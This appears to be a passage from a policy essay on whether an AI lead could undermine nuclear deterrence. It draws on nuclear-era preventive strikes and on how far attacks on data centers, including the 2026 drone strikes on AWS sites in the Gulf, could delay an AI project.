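In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist gives a more theoretical reason for doubt, arguing that more sensors and faster computers will not give commanders a complete view of the battlefield. Lin (2025) explains the two parts of this argument in *More Data Is Not the Answer*.

The enemy may have planted the data an AI relies on. To decide which reports to ignore, the AI needs a theory of which sources are unreliable. It cannot get that theory from the data alone, since any evidence about reliability might itself be false.

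The second is *computational complexity*, the study of how much more computing a problem requires as it grows. If one satellite sees ten trucks and another sees ten trucks an hour later, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the two sets. A third satellite provides more information but raises the number of possible matches to about 13 trillion. A program does not have to check them all, but Geist argues that in the hardest cases the work grows faster than any computer could keep up with. If the trucks move every night, such a calculation would finish too late to locate them.

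Fearon relies on Geist for the view that a disarming strike may be computationally impossible even for a superintelligence. He also cites *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 working paper by Geist and Alvin Moon on how computational complexity and the laws of physics would constrain AGI. Physics limits a sensor's range in water, for instance, however good its software is.

Lin points out that the argument from complexity applies to the worst possible case, and real battlefields may be easier. Programs can also find approximate answers with far less computing, which might be enough for an attacker that had warheads to spare and needed only a small search area for each truck. But Lin warns that such shortcuts depend on assumptions about the enemy, and the enemy has every reason to make them false. Winter-Levy broadly agrees that deterrence will hold but, unlike Geist, does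 not call the problem impossible.

Geist's work also complicates the list of superweapons. Hendrycks and colleagues include the fog of war machine among the threats to deterrence because it could hide an attacker's intentions. Such machines are one of the central ideas in Geist's book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz 2025). In Geist's account, AI is most useful to the defender, which knows its own forces and can test its deceptions on them before an attack. The same technology could make a first strike more of a surprise but less likely to work.

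### The case from falling costs

The most specific recent argument against Fearon's position comes from Pimpale (2026), who argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the defender spends ten dollars for every dollar its enemy spends. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while missiles still cost the enemy $1 million each, the ratio would reverse. Pimpale thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s.

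With costs that low, the leading state could launch enough radar and laser satellites to sweep the oceans, use underwater drones to follow the submarines the satellites found, and keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken the moral taboo on nuclear weapons.

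Pimpale's argument names specific weapons, so it avoids the charge of Calvinball and its figures can be checked. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware by about a factor of ten, mainly by automating office work, and cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, which includes welding, assembly and materials as well as engineers' time. Pimpale has some reason to expect savings there, since a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can sell for more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

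A tenfold saving would also cut the cost of the $10 million interceptor only to $1 million, the price of the missile it has to stop. In the example where the cost advantage shifts to the defender, the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold. The enemy could still add cheap decoys. Sanchez's doubts about finding submarines from space also apply to the proposed satellites. Pimpale has shown that an AI lead could make deterrence much more expensive to maintain, but there is little evidence that a disarming strike would be affordable by the mid-2030s.

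### If AI progress is very fast

Most of Fearon's countermeasures take time. Winter-Levy suggests comparing how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly the threatened state can adapt. If the advantage arrives before the state adapts, there is a *window of vulnerability* in which a first strike might succeed.

Some changes to nuclear forces are very slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which began construction in 2020 and should be finished in 2031. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. If AI compressed decades of research into a year or two, a state could not build new submarines in time to answer a breakthrough in detection.

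Other responses are much faster. A government can disperse its missile trucks, keep more submarines at sea or put bombers on alert within days, without advanced AI. The attacker would also need time to build and launch its satellites and interceptors, train the people who use them and rewrite its war plans. A rival could watch much of that construction.

The exception is software that makes better use of data a state already has. The United States probably holds far more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. If a new AI model found every Chinese launcher in that archive, China might see no sign of it. Secret access to China's command network would be equally hard to notice. Fearon's reply is weakest against this combination, because the defender cannot respond to a danger it does not know about.

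The attacker would still have no way to test the result. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy, asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Today a president probably would not. A president whose AI had been right about thousands of other things might be more willing to believe it, even though none of those successes would prove that it had distinguished China's weapons from decoys. Fearon's argument would therefore still partly hold in a fast intelligence explosion, because the attacker could not rehearse the attack even if the defender had no time to respond.

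### Pressure on a state that keeps its missiles

An AI leader might not need to disarm its rivals if it could dominate them through wealth, cyberattacks or propaganda. Fearon answers with the example of North Korea, whose population is 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, a country that small would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Today North Korea's arsenal makes an invasion very unlikely, and America's wealth and much larger arsenal have not persuaded North Korea's leaders to give up their weapons. Winter-Levy puts the combined economies of the United States and South Korea at about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. An AI boom that made the United States ten times richer would widen that gap, but the existing gap has not made North Korea obey.

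Fearon explains this by comparing conventional conflict to a wrestling match and nuclear conflict to an auction. The stronger wrestler usually wins, but a weaker bidder can win an auction if it cares more about the prize. Nuclear states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually outbid one that only wants a concession.

The comparison also shows that nuclear weapons cannot protect a state's lesser interests. Few governments would risk destruction over a lost export market or a distant ally, and Fearon accepts that AI-enabled forces might seize marginal territory from a nuclear state. A state leading in AI could make many such gains, each too small to justify a nuclear threat, until its rival was no longer a great power, though still safe from invasion. Leaders in Beijing or Moscow would care a great deal about that loss, even though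 it would fall well short of complete domination.

Propaganda could be a greater danger. If AI could control what an enemy's officers or voters believed, the enemy's nuclear weapons would be of little use, because the people in charge of them might no longer want to resist. Fearon concedes this, but he thinks AI-generated propaganda is more likely to leave societies divided and distrustful than to unite them behind a foreign power's message. Nobody has specified how AI would gain such control over a whole population, so this part of the case for a strategic monopoly is very hard to assess.

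### What follows for the risk of war

AI can make nuclear war more likely without making a disarming strike possible. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also worry that fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch. Winter-Levy adds that measures to protect an arsenal, such as driving launchers faster or letting junior officers order a launch, raise the risk of accidents. Horowitz (2026) finds that confidence in a second strike seems to make states less likely to adopt AI in ways that could speed up escalation.

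A state that expects its deterrent to fail also has the usual motive for preventive action. Pimpale lists sabotaging the leader's AI training as an option for a state that is falling behind, but says it would work only before the lead became too large. Political leaders might attempt sabotage even if Fearon is right about the technology, because their beliefs can matter more than the facts.

A declining state has much less reason to attack if it expects nuclear deterrence to hold. In the first worked example in *Why a rival's growing lead can make war look rational*, war was worth 4 to the declining state and peace only 1, because under peace it would lose everything after the first year. If its nuclear weapons let it keep 40% of the disputed goods permanently, peace would be worth up to 4.6 (1 + 0.9 × 4), and waiting would be the better choice.

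The cost of war would also be far above the 1 assumed in that example. If China bombed American data centers, or the United States bombed Chinese ones, the attacker would risk its own cities to prevent a loss that its nuclear arsenal already limits.

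## What states did about rivals' nuclear programs

Since the 1940s, governments have repeatedly had to decide whether to use force to stop a rival from getting a nuclear weapon that they expected to change the balance of power. Their decisions are the closest historical precedent for the AI case. They considered attacks more often than they carried them out, and nearly every physical strike hit a country that had no nuclear weapons.

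### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. In the late 1940s, the United States thought about attacking to stay ahead, whereas in the five-step argument about AI, a trailing state attacks the leader. An AI leader might also be tempted to attack to keep its lead.

American officers knew their atomic monopoly would be short. In January 1947 a senior Army planner, Albert Wedemeyer, warned that the Soviets would have atomic weapons within a few years and could launch a surprise attack. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that proposals to strike first reached the president. A board that studied the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini concluded that offensive measures would be the only effective defense, and that the country must be ready to use them before an enemy could do serious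 damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, marked the paragraphs containing these conclusions for President Truman's attention.

Gentile calls all of this preventive war, although the board's proposal was closer to preemption. General Orvil Anderson went further, arguing that an enemy commits an act of war simply by building a force intended to destroy the United States. After Anderson recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, the Air Force chief of staff removed him as head of the Air War College.

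Preventive war never became policy. According to Gentile, this was because Americans believed their country should not strike first, and nobody could say what would justify doing so. NSC-68, a major policy paper of April 1950, warned that a surprise attack would repel many Americans and allies, and that victory would do little to win the contest of ideas with communism.

There were also military reasons to doubt preventive war. A 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry without breaking the population's will to fight. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. Sole possession of the bomb was therefore not a decisive strategic advantage, at least with the bombs and bombers of the time, and the monopoly ended without a war.

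### What Bertrand Russell proposed

Hendrycks and colleagues write that Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, though scholars disagree about whether he did. Russell wanted a world government with enough armed force to prevent wars. In October 1945 he suggested that a Western-led confederation invite the Soviet Union to join and give it time to consider. He thought war would be justified if it still refused, and added that a pretext "would not be difficult to find."

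Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* argues that Bertrand Russell proposed a conditional threat meant to prevent war. The Soviet Union could avoid an attack by accepting international control of atomic energy. The paper contrasts Russell with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly asked why the United States should bomb the Soviets tomorrow rather than today.

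Much of the dispute concerns a talk that Russell gave at Westminster School in London in November 1948. Nigel Lawson, a pupil there and later Britain's finance minister, remembered Russell calling for a nuclear attack before the Soviets had the bomb. The meeting's organizer supported Lawson's account in a letter to the *Spectator* (Sibthorp (1970), *Philosophic doubt*) and recalled how hard it had been to explain the talk away to the press. Time magazine later quoted Russell as saying that the choice was between "a war against Russia before she has the atom" and surrender. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, replied that Lawson had forgotten the condition Russell began with, "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in."

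Russell added to the confusion by denying in 1953 that he had ever favored such threats. He admitted in a 1959 letter, reprinted in The Spectator (1970), that the denial was wrong.

The condition in Russell's proposal matters less than his defenders suggest. Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, points out that Stalin would have given in only if he believed the threat, and that he would probably have believed it only if Truman had committed himself publicly and irrevocably. The policy was therefore either a bluff that would fail or a real commitment to mass killing. Any government that threatens to attack a rival's AI project would face the same choice.

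### American plans against China's program

According to one of his advisers, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how seriously his administration considered preventing such a test. American intelligence knew that China was building nuclear plants but had few details. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, which is made in reactors, because the other nuclear powers had started that way.

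Kennedy hoped for Soviet help against China's nuclear program. In July 1963 his envoy Averell Harriman sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest and predicted that having the bomb would make China more restrained. The Joint Chiefs listed options ranging from sabotage and blockade to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called open force unrealistic, because China might retaliate and, even if forced to sign a test ban, might not keep to it.

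In September 1963 Kennedy discussed commando raids with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for conventional bombing, but it required so many flights that they also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia. China would remain far weaker than the United States and would want the bomb mainly to deter attacks on its own territory. In April 1964 Johnson added that a strike would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. He noted that the United States might not have found all the sites and that China would probably rebuild underground.

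On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test happen rather than launch an unprovoked attack. Johnson and his advisers were still willing to act jointly with the Soviets, but the Soviet ambassador again declined to discuss it. Johnson also wanted to avoid war with China, and he faced an election within weeks.

China tested its bomb on 16 October. The day before, CIA scientists had written that a test could come at any time but that they expected it within the next six to eight months. They were also wrong about the fuel, which was enriched uranium. A plant at Lanzhou had been producing it since January, although Robert Johnson had thought the plant might never be finished. Analysts had concentrated on a suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou, so a raid on Baotou alone would have left the uranium plant intact.

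According to the National Security Archive (2001), Taiwan's president, Chiang Kai-shek, pressed unsuccessfully for strikes after China's nuclear test. China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the aggression Kennedy had feared did not follow. Burr and Richelson judge that an attack would have done far more harm than good.

### Other attacks that governments considered

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes many other plans that came to nothing:

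| Period | State considering an attack | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's Dimona site | Egypt had plans but did not strike |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Moscow made threats during a border conflict |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | Washington did not agree to help |
| 1981 | Libya | Israel's Dimona site | Iraq and the Soviet Union had little interest in helping |
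| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan's Kahuta plant | India called off one raid at the last minute |
| 1984 | Pakistan | India | Pakistan did not strike |
| 1991 | South Korea | North Korea | South Korea did not strike |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | The two countries reached a deal |

Some of these were close calls. William Perry, the American defense secretary during the North Korean crisis, later said the United States had been prepared to risk a war. Fuhrmann thinks an Indian strike on Kahuta might well have started one.

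States attacked nuclear facilities more than a dozen times between 1942 and 2007, mostly during wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies repeatedly attacked a plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear program, and Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. Fuhrmann counts only a handful of attacks outside such wars. They include American and British strikes on Iraq in the 1990s, which were linked to a dispute over weapons inspections, and two surprise raids by Israel.

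### Israel's strikes on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981, Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. Iraq said the reactor was for research, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had access to it. Israel's leaders believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for bombs. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started up because an attack on a running reactor could cause a meltdown. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

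The raid on Osirak destroyed the reactor but may have strengthened Iraq's desire for a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid triggered a secret weapons program where none had existed. Without the reactor, Iraq had to take a slower, harder technical route. The program was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that the raid caused much delay, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

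In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities but missed some because it did not know about them. The war and the inspections that followed ended the program. Iraq's failure to build a bomb is therefore weak evidence that the 1981 raid worked.

Syria is a better example of success. By 2007 it had almost finished a reactor at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the raid would be easy but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning or public justification. So Israel bombed the reactor that September. Syria bulldozed the remains, and few governments objected.

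### Stuxnet and the 2025 strikes on Iran

In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm built to damage the fast-spinning centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. The worm changed their speed while sending normal readings to the operators. Journalists traced it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and Iran soon replaced them. Iranian hackers later attacked American banks, but there was no war. The operation supports the argument that sabotage can tempt states that are unwilling to go to war, though it delayed Iran's program only briefly.

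By 2025 Iran's program was much larger. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. In March, American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a bomb. Israel attacked on 13 June, hitting nuclear sites and air defenses and killing scientists and military commanders. On 22 June American aircraft dropped 14 of the largest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired missiles at a third site, Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a smaller number at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire halted the fighting after 12 days.

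Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, warned in the first days of the war that Israel's attack might make an Iranian bomb inevitable. The war was preventive, although the title describes it as preemptive.

American officials disagreed about how long the strikes had delayed Iran's program. An early military intelligence assessment put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. The strikes destroyed equipment, but they also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the IAEA in July, after which inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. Iraq's secret program took a decade to approach a bomb, so an attack's eventual effect is hard to judge within months.

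### Which programs states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) statistically analyzed every case they found between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Attacks and plans to attack were more likely when the two states had fought violently before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same result for past violence. This rules out a calculation error in that result but does not test it on new cases.

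Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's own account of individual cases, in which the military consequences helped dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and fear of condemnation helped dissuade India. The discrepancy may arise because the dataset includes plans as well as attacks. A government may begin planning a strike because it is frightened, then drop the plan once it has worked out the likely consequences.

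For AI, these predictors fit an American attack on a Chinese project better than a Chinese attack on an American one. The two countries fought each other in the Korean War and their interests diverge, but only China is an autocracy. Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, so a Chinese attack would have little precedent.

A state that attacked to stop a rival's bid for AI monopoly would be attacking a stronger country. In the peacetime strikes on nuclear programs, powerful states attacked weaker ones. A study summarized in *Replication Data for: Unfair fights* finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the rising state starts out much weaker than its rival, and that the risk is not especially high as the rising state nears parity. Weaker states such as Libya wanted to attack a stronger enemy's nuclear program but could not do it alone.

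The United States and China also have nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's survey includes only one strike on a nuclear-armed state's facilities. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona site and missed. The Soviet Union threatened China in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, but did not attack. These cases suggest that nuclear weapons protect a country's research sites as well as its cities.

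Nuclear weapons might protect a state's AI project less than they protected its nuclear program. Once China had the bomb, a Soviet strike could no longer stop China from getting it. A state that attacked an AI project might still hope to stop the target from finishing it, even if the target already had nuclear weapons. No case from the nuclear era involves a target that was still developing a potentially decisive technology and could already retaliate with nuclear weapons.

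### Whether attacks delay programs or drive them on

Of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, those made in peacetime caused modest delays. Wartime raids were less effective, because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important facilities were. The successful strikes came well before the target state was close to having a bomb.

Governments tend to attack at the wrong time by this standard, since attacks in Bas and Coe's data were more common when a program seemed close to success. An early strike can destroy the one facility a program depends on, but at that stage the attacker has little evidence that the target wants a bomb. By the time the evidence is strong, the target may have several sites, some of them underground. More than a decade before the 2025 war, Fuhrmann noted that Iran already had at least six important facilities, while Iraq and Syria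 had each depended on one main facility when Israel attacked them.

An attack can also make the target more likely to want a bomb. Suppose a country has a 30% chance of deciding to build one and would need five years. If a strike extends the time to ten years but raises the chance to 80%, the attacker is safer between years five and ten and in much more danger after that. Iraq after 1981 roughly fits this pattern. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* adds that a strike can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

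The value of a delay depends on what the attacker does with it. Robert Johnson's estimate of four or five years is about the break-even point in the earlier worked example. In a fast AI race, even a one-year delay might let a rival catch up. *Whether an AI project can be stopped, and for how long* considers how much attacks on data centers could delay a project.

### How AI projects differ from nuclear programs

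Civilian uses gave nuclear facilities little protection from attack. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power plant at Bushehr. Suspicion was often reasonable, since India used a Canadian-supplied research reactor to prepare its first nuclear test. But inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, and power plants generally need far less enrichment than bombs. AI has no comparable dividing line. Different customers might use the same model to design drugs and missiles, and the same data center might serve hospitals and banks. An attacker would find it harder to show that it had hit a weapons program, and would probably harm far more civilians who depended on the target.

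Another difference is that governments owned the nuclear programs in these cases, so an attacker knew whom to threaten and who could order a halt. AI companies often have investors, staff and computers in several countries. If China bombed an American company's data center in the Persian Gulf, it would also be attacking the host country. A threat to the company might not reach anyone in Washington with the authority to stop the project, and officials there might not fully understand the work they were being told to stop.

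Rivals would also have less warning that an AI project was about to succeed. American satellites photographed a 340-foot tower at the Lop Nur test site before China's first nuclear test, and aircraft collected radioactive debris after it. Analysts still misjudged the date of the test and the fuel used in the bomb. An AI project needs no test tower, and its developers may not know in advance whether the next model will speed up research enough to create a permanent lead.

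## Whether an AI project can be stopped, and for how long

An attack could probably interrupt a large AI project for months, but ending one would be much harder. The attacker would have to destroy or disable several things at once, and some of them are easy to copy.

### What a project depends on

The replacement times in this table are rough. Except in the row for chip factories, they assume that the owner can still buy chips.

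| What the project needs | How concentrated it is | How visible it is to a rival | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | A few companies own most of them, at many sites | Partly | Months |
| Chip factories | Extremely, with the most important in Taiwan | Fully | Years |
| Data centers | Several very large sites and many smaller ones | Fully from the outside | Months to a year or more |
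| Power | One site can use as much as a city | Fully | Months |
| Trained models | Copies can be anywhere | Hardly at all | Hours or days, from a copy |
| Methods | Spread among the staff of several companies | Hardly at all | Little to replace |
| People | A few companies employ most leading researchers | Partly | Years to train, but others have similar skills |

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. They spread it across multiple sites. When Epoch AI launched its database of the largest sites, 13 big American data centers held only about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide.

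The largest sites are impossible to hide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of a Chinese site from commercial satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on each roof and looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapor above a cooling tower. One group of buildings had so little cooling that it probably held no powerful AI chips. But photographs cannot show whether the chips are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions.

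Power plants are just as visible but easier to replace. The company that built Colossus 2, a giant data center in Memphis, Tennessee, installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi to get the site running quickly.

A trained model is a set of files, so its owner can keep copies in several cities. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by one researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. If a company sent a copy to another site every night, it would lose at most a day of training to a missile strike, plus the time needed to find other chips. Hidden tampering could set a project back further, since a developer that took six weeks to notice the damage might have to repeat all six. Hendrycks and colleagues think such sabotage could be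 hard to detect, because training is unpredictable and a developer might blame a disappointing model on bad luck.

Methods are even harder to destroy, because people at several competing companies know them and have them in their notes. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in 2025, but killing one company's AI researchers would leave its competitors with much of the same knowledge. An attacker might do better to recruit an insider. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an American crash program would need to employ many Chinese nationals, which would give both governments reason to worry about divided loyalties.

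### Whether large sites can be protected

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend a data center on the surface against hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course. They say building underground instead could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and enlarging the site later would be nearly impossible. The builders would also have to keep out spies and saboteurs throughout construction, and a rival could still threaten something else the country valued.

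The lost time is probably the most serious of these problems. If a surface site takes 18 months to build, a buried copy begun on the same day would open three to six years after the surface site. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, even with a three-year delay, the largest surface site would be about 35 times as powerful as the buried one by the time the buried one opened. The trend may well slow, because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But even if the doubling time rose to two years, the largest surface site would be nearly three times as powerful.

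A project could also spread its work over many ordinary buildings. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a developer could move training to other facilities after an attack, rebuild what it had lost, or rely on methods that do not need one central site. Dispersal slows training, however, because chips training the same model must constantly exchange results, and this takes longer over long distances. In a reply below the article, a *Superintelligence Strategy* coauthor says that all current large-scale development is centralized enough for a state to cripple it. This claim is more convincing for a single training run than for a whole country's AI industry.

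### The attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began striking Iran. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belong to Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and another drone came down near a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. Amazon confirmed the strikes, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the American military.

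The explosions damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire suppression did further damage. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that banking and payment services failed. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate sites that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the attack disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, so the usual backup plans failed.

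AWS warned from the start that recovery would be slow. *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war* (The Times of Israel) reports that AWS later stopped billing customers in both regions and said repairs would take several months. On 15 September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of the UAE zones. Customers could not access data they had stored only there. But *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that most customers had already resumed work in other regions by using backups or copying data that was still accessible. AWS was replacing the damaged equipment and gave no completion date.

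These attacks, which Iran carried out without needing hypersonic missiles, support the claim that large sites are hard to protect. They also support the case for backups, since a company with copies elsewhere stayed in business after losing a building.

The six months are a poor guide to how long an American training site would be out of action. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles struck the Bahrain site months after the drones did, so the September announcement reflects more than the first attack. A company also has little reason to rush expensive chips into a building that may be hit again. A site in Tennessee might recover much faster if a single strike were followed by peace, but it might not recover at all during a long war.

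A training project would be harder to move than most of Amazon's customers' systems were. A bank can run its payment system on a small part of another data center, but a developer training a leading model may need hundreds of thousands of chips that work closely together, and other customers are probably already using them. The danger also seems to be affecting plans for new data centers. The UAE is considering putting data centers underground, and OpenAI has still not signed a lease at a vast complex there that it agreed to join in May 2025.

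### How soon training could resume

For the United States as a whole, losing the largest site would cost surprisingly little time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the three biggest in November 2026:

- New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts
- Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts
- OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at about 824 megawatts.

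For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. If electrical power is a fair guide to computing power, the second site is only about one month behind the first on the seven-month doubling trend, and the third is a little over two months behind. To set the record back by a year, an attacker would have to disable every site above about 320 megawatts, which would take a large bombing campaign against the American mainland.

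Losing a data center could hurt one company much more than the country. If OpenAI lost the Abilene data center, it could not simply move into a building that a competitor was using. The government could order the competitor to make room. It would also have plenty of computing power to draw on, since most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading AI developers, according to Epoch AI. That share may shrink within a few years as those developers take more. It is also already in use, so every chip moved to the damaged project would be taken from other work, such as search engines, drug research or customer service.

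Rebuilding can be fast when chips are available. The company now called SpaceXAI put 100,000 AI chips into a disused appliance factory in Memphis in 122 days, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10*. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Colossus 2, another of the company's data centers, cost an estimated $35.8 billion, about a sixth of what Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026.

Judging by these figures, destroying one American site might delay a project by a few weeks if the project could borrow chips, and by four months to a year if it had to rebuild. Nobody has tested this estimate. Repeated attacks, a shortage of chips, or workers too afraid to return would lengthen the delay.

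The MIRI essay similarly predicts that sabotage in general would delay AI development without preventing it. Its author has taken part in games that simulate an AI race between the United States and China. Players commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both sides kept making progress, but more slowly. Neither hacking nor even missile strikes halted AI development in any of the games the author had seen. These games are weak evidence because they reflect their designers' assumptions, but their results are consistent with what happened to Amazon's customers.

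### Why the size of the lead matters

A six-month delay could decide a race if the leader is three months ahead, but it changes little if the lead is three years.

In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, the waiting times between models are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and so on. The leader's progress becomes explosive as month 24 approaches, and a rival one year behind reaches the same point around month 36. If an attack in month 10 stops the leader for six months, the leader reaches that point around month 30, when the rival has finished only two models. The attack halves the lead, but the leader still wins. To get ahead, the rival would have to stop the leader for more than 12 months, and the former leader would then have the stronger motive to attack.

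Retaliation can cancel the gain from an attack. If the leader struck back and delayed the rival by six months too, its lead would return to a full year. The two countries would have damaged each other's industries, perhaps at the risk of nuclear war, and only postponed the result.

The timing of an attack matters as well as its length. By month 23, the leader in the example has finished four models. An attack then would still delay the next model by six months, but the leader could use those four to design weapons, improve its defenses or find the saboteurs. An earlier attack would leave the leader with fewer models but, as with nuclear programs, would rest on weaker evidence.

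Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States when they wrote their article. A successful attack might cause a delay of about that length, so sabotage could look more useful against an AI project than it did against a nuclear program, where the target still finished its bomb after a delay of several years. According to the reply to their article, measuring a lead in months can be misleading, because six months would mean a much larger gap in ability during an intelligence explosion.

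A rival could also close the gap by stealing the leader's model, which is why the reply counts theft as sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a leading model if it chose to. Theft destroys nothing, and the victim cannot undo it. But the thief gets only the current model, and a leader with far more chips could soon train a better one.

### How unequal the two sides' targets are

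The United States has much more to hit, and China would find its losses harder to replace. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026) show the difference with estimates of computing power at one leading site in each country. The estimates are in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's leading AI chips.

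| | Colossus 2, Tennessee | Huawei's Horinger site, Inner Mongolia |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 946 megawatts | 170 megawatts |
| Estimated cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Projected computing power | 1,824,000 in early 2027 | 141,000 in early 2028 |

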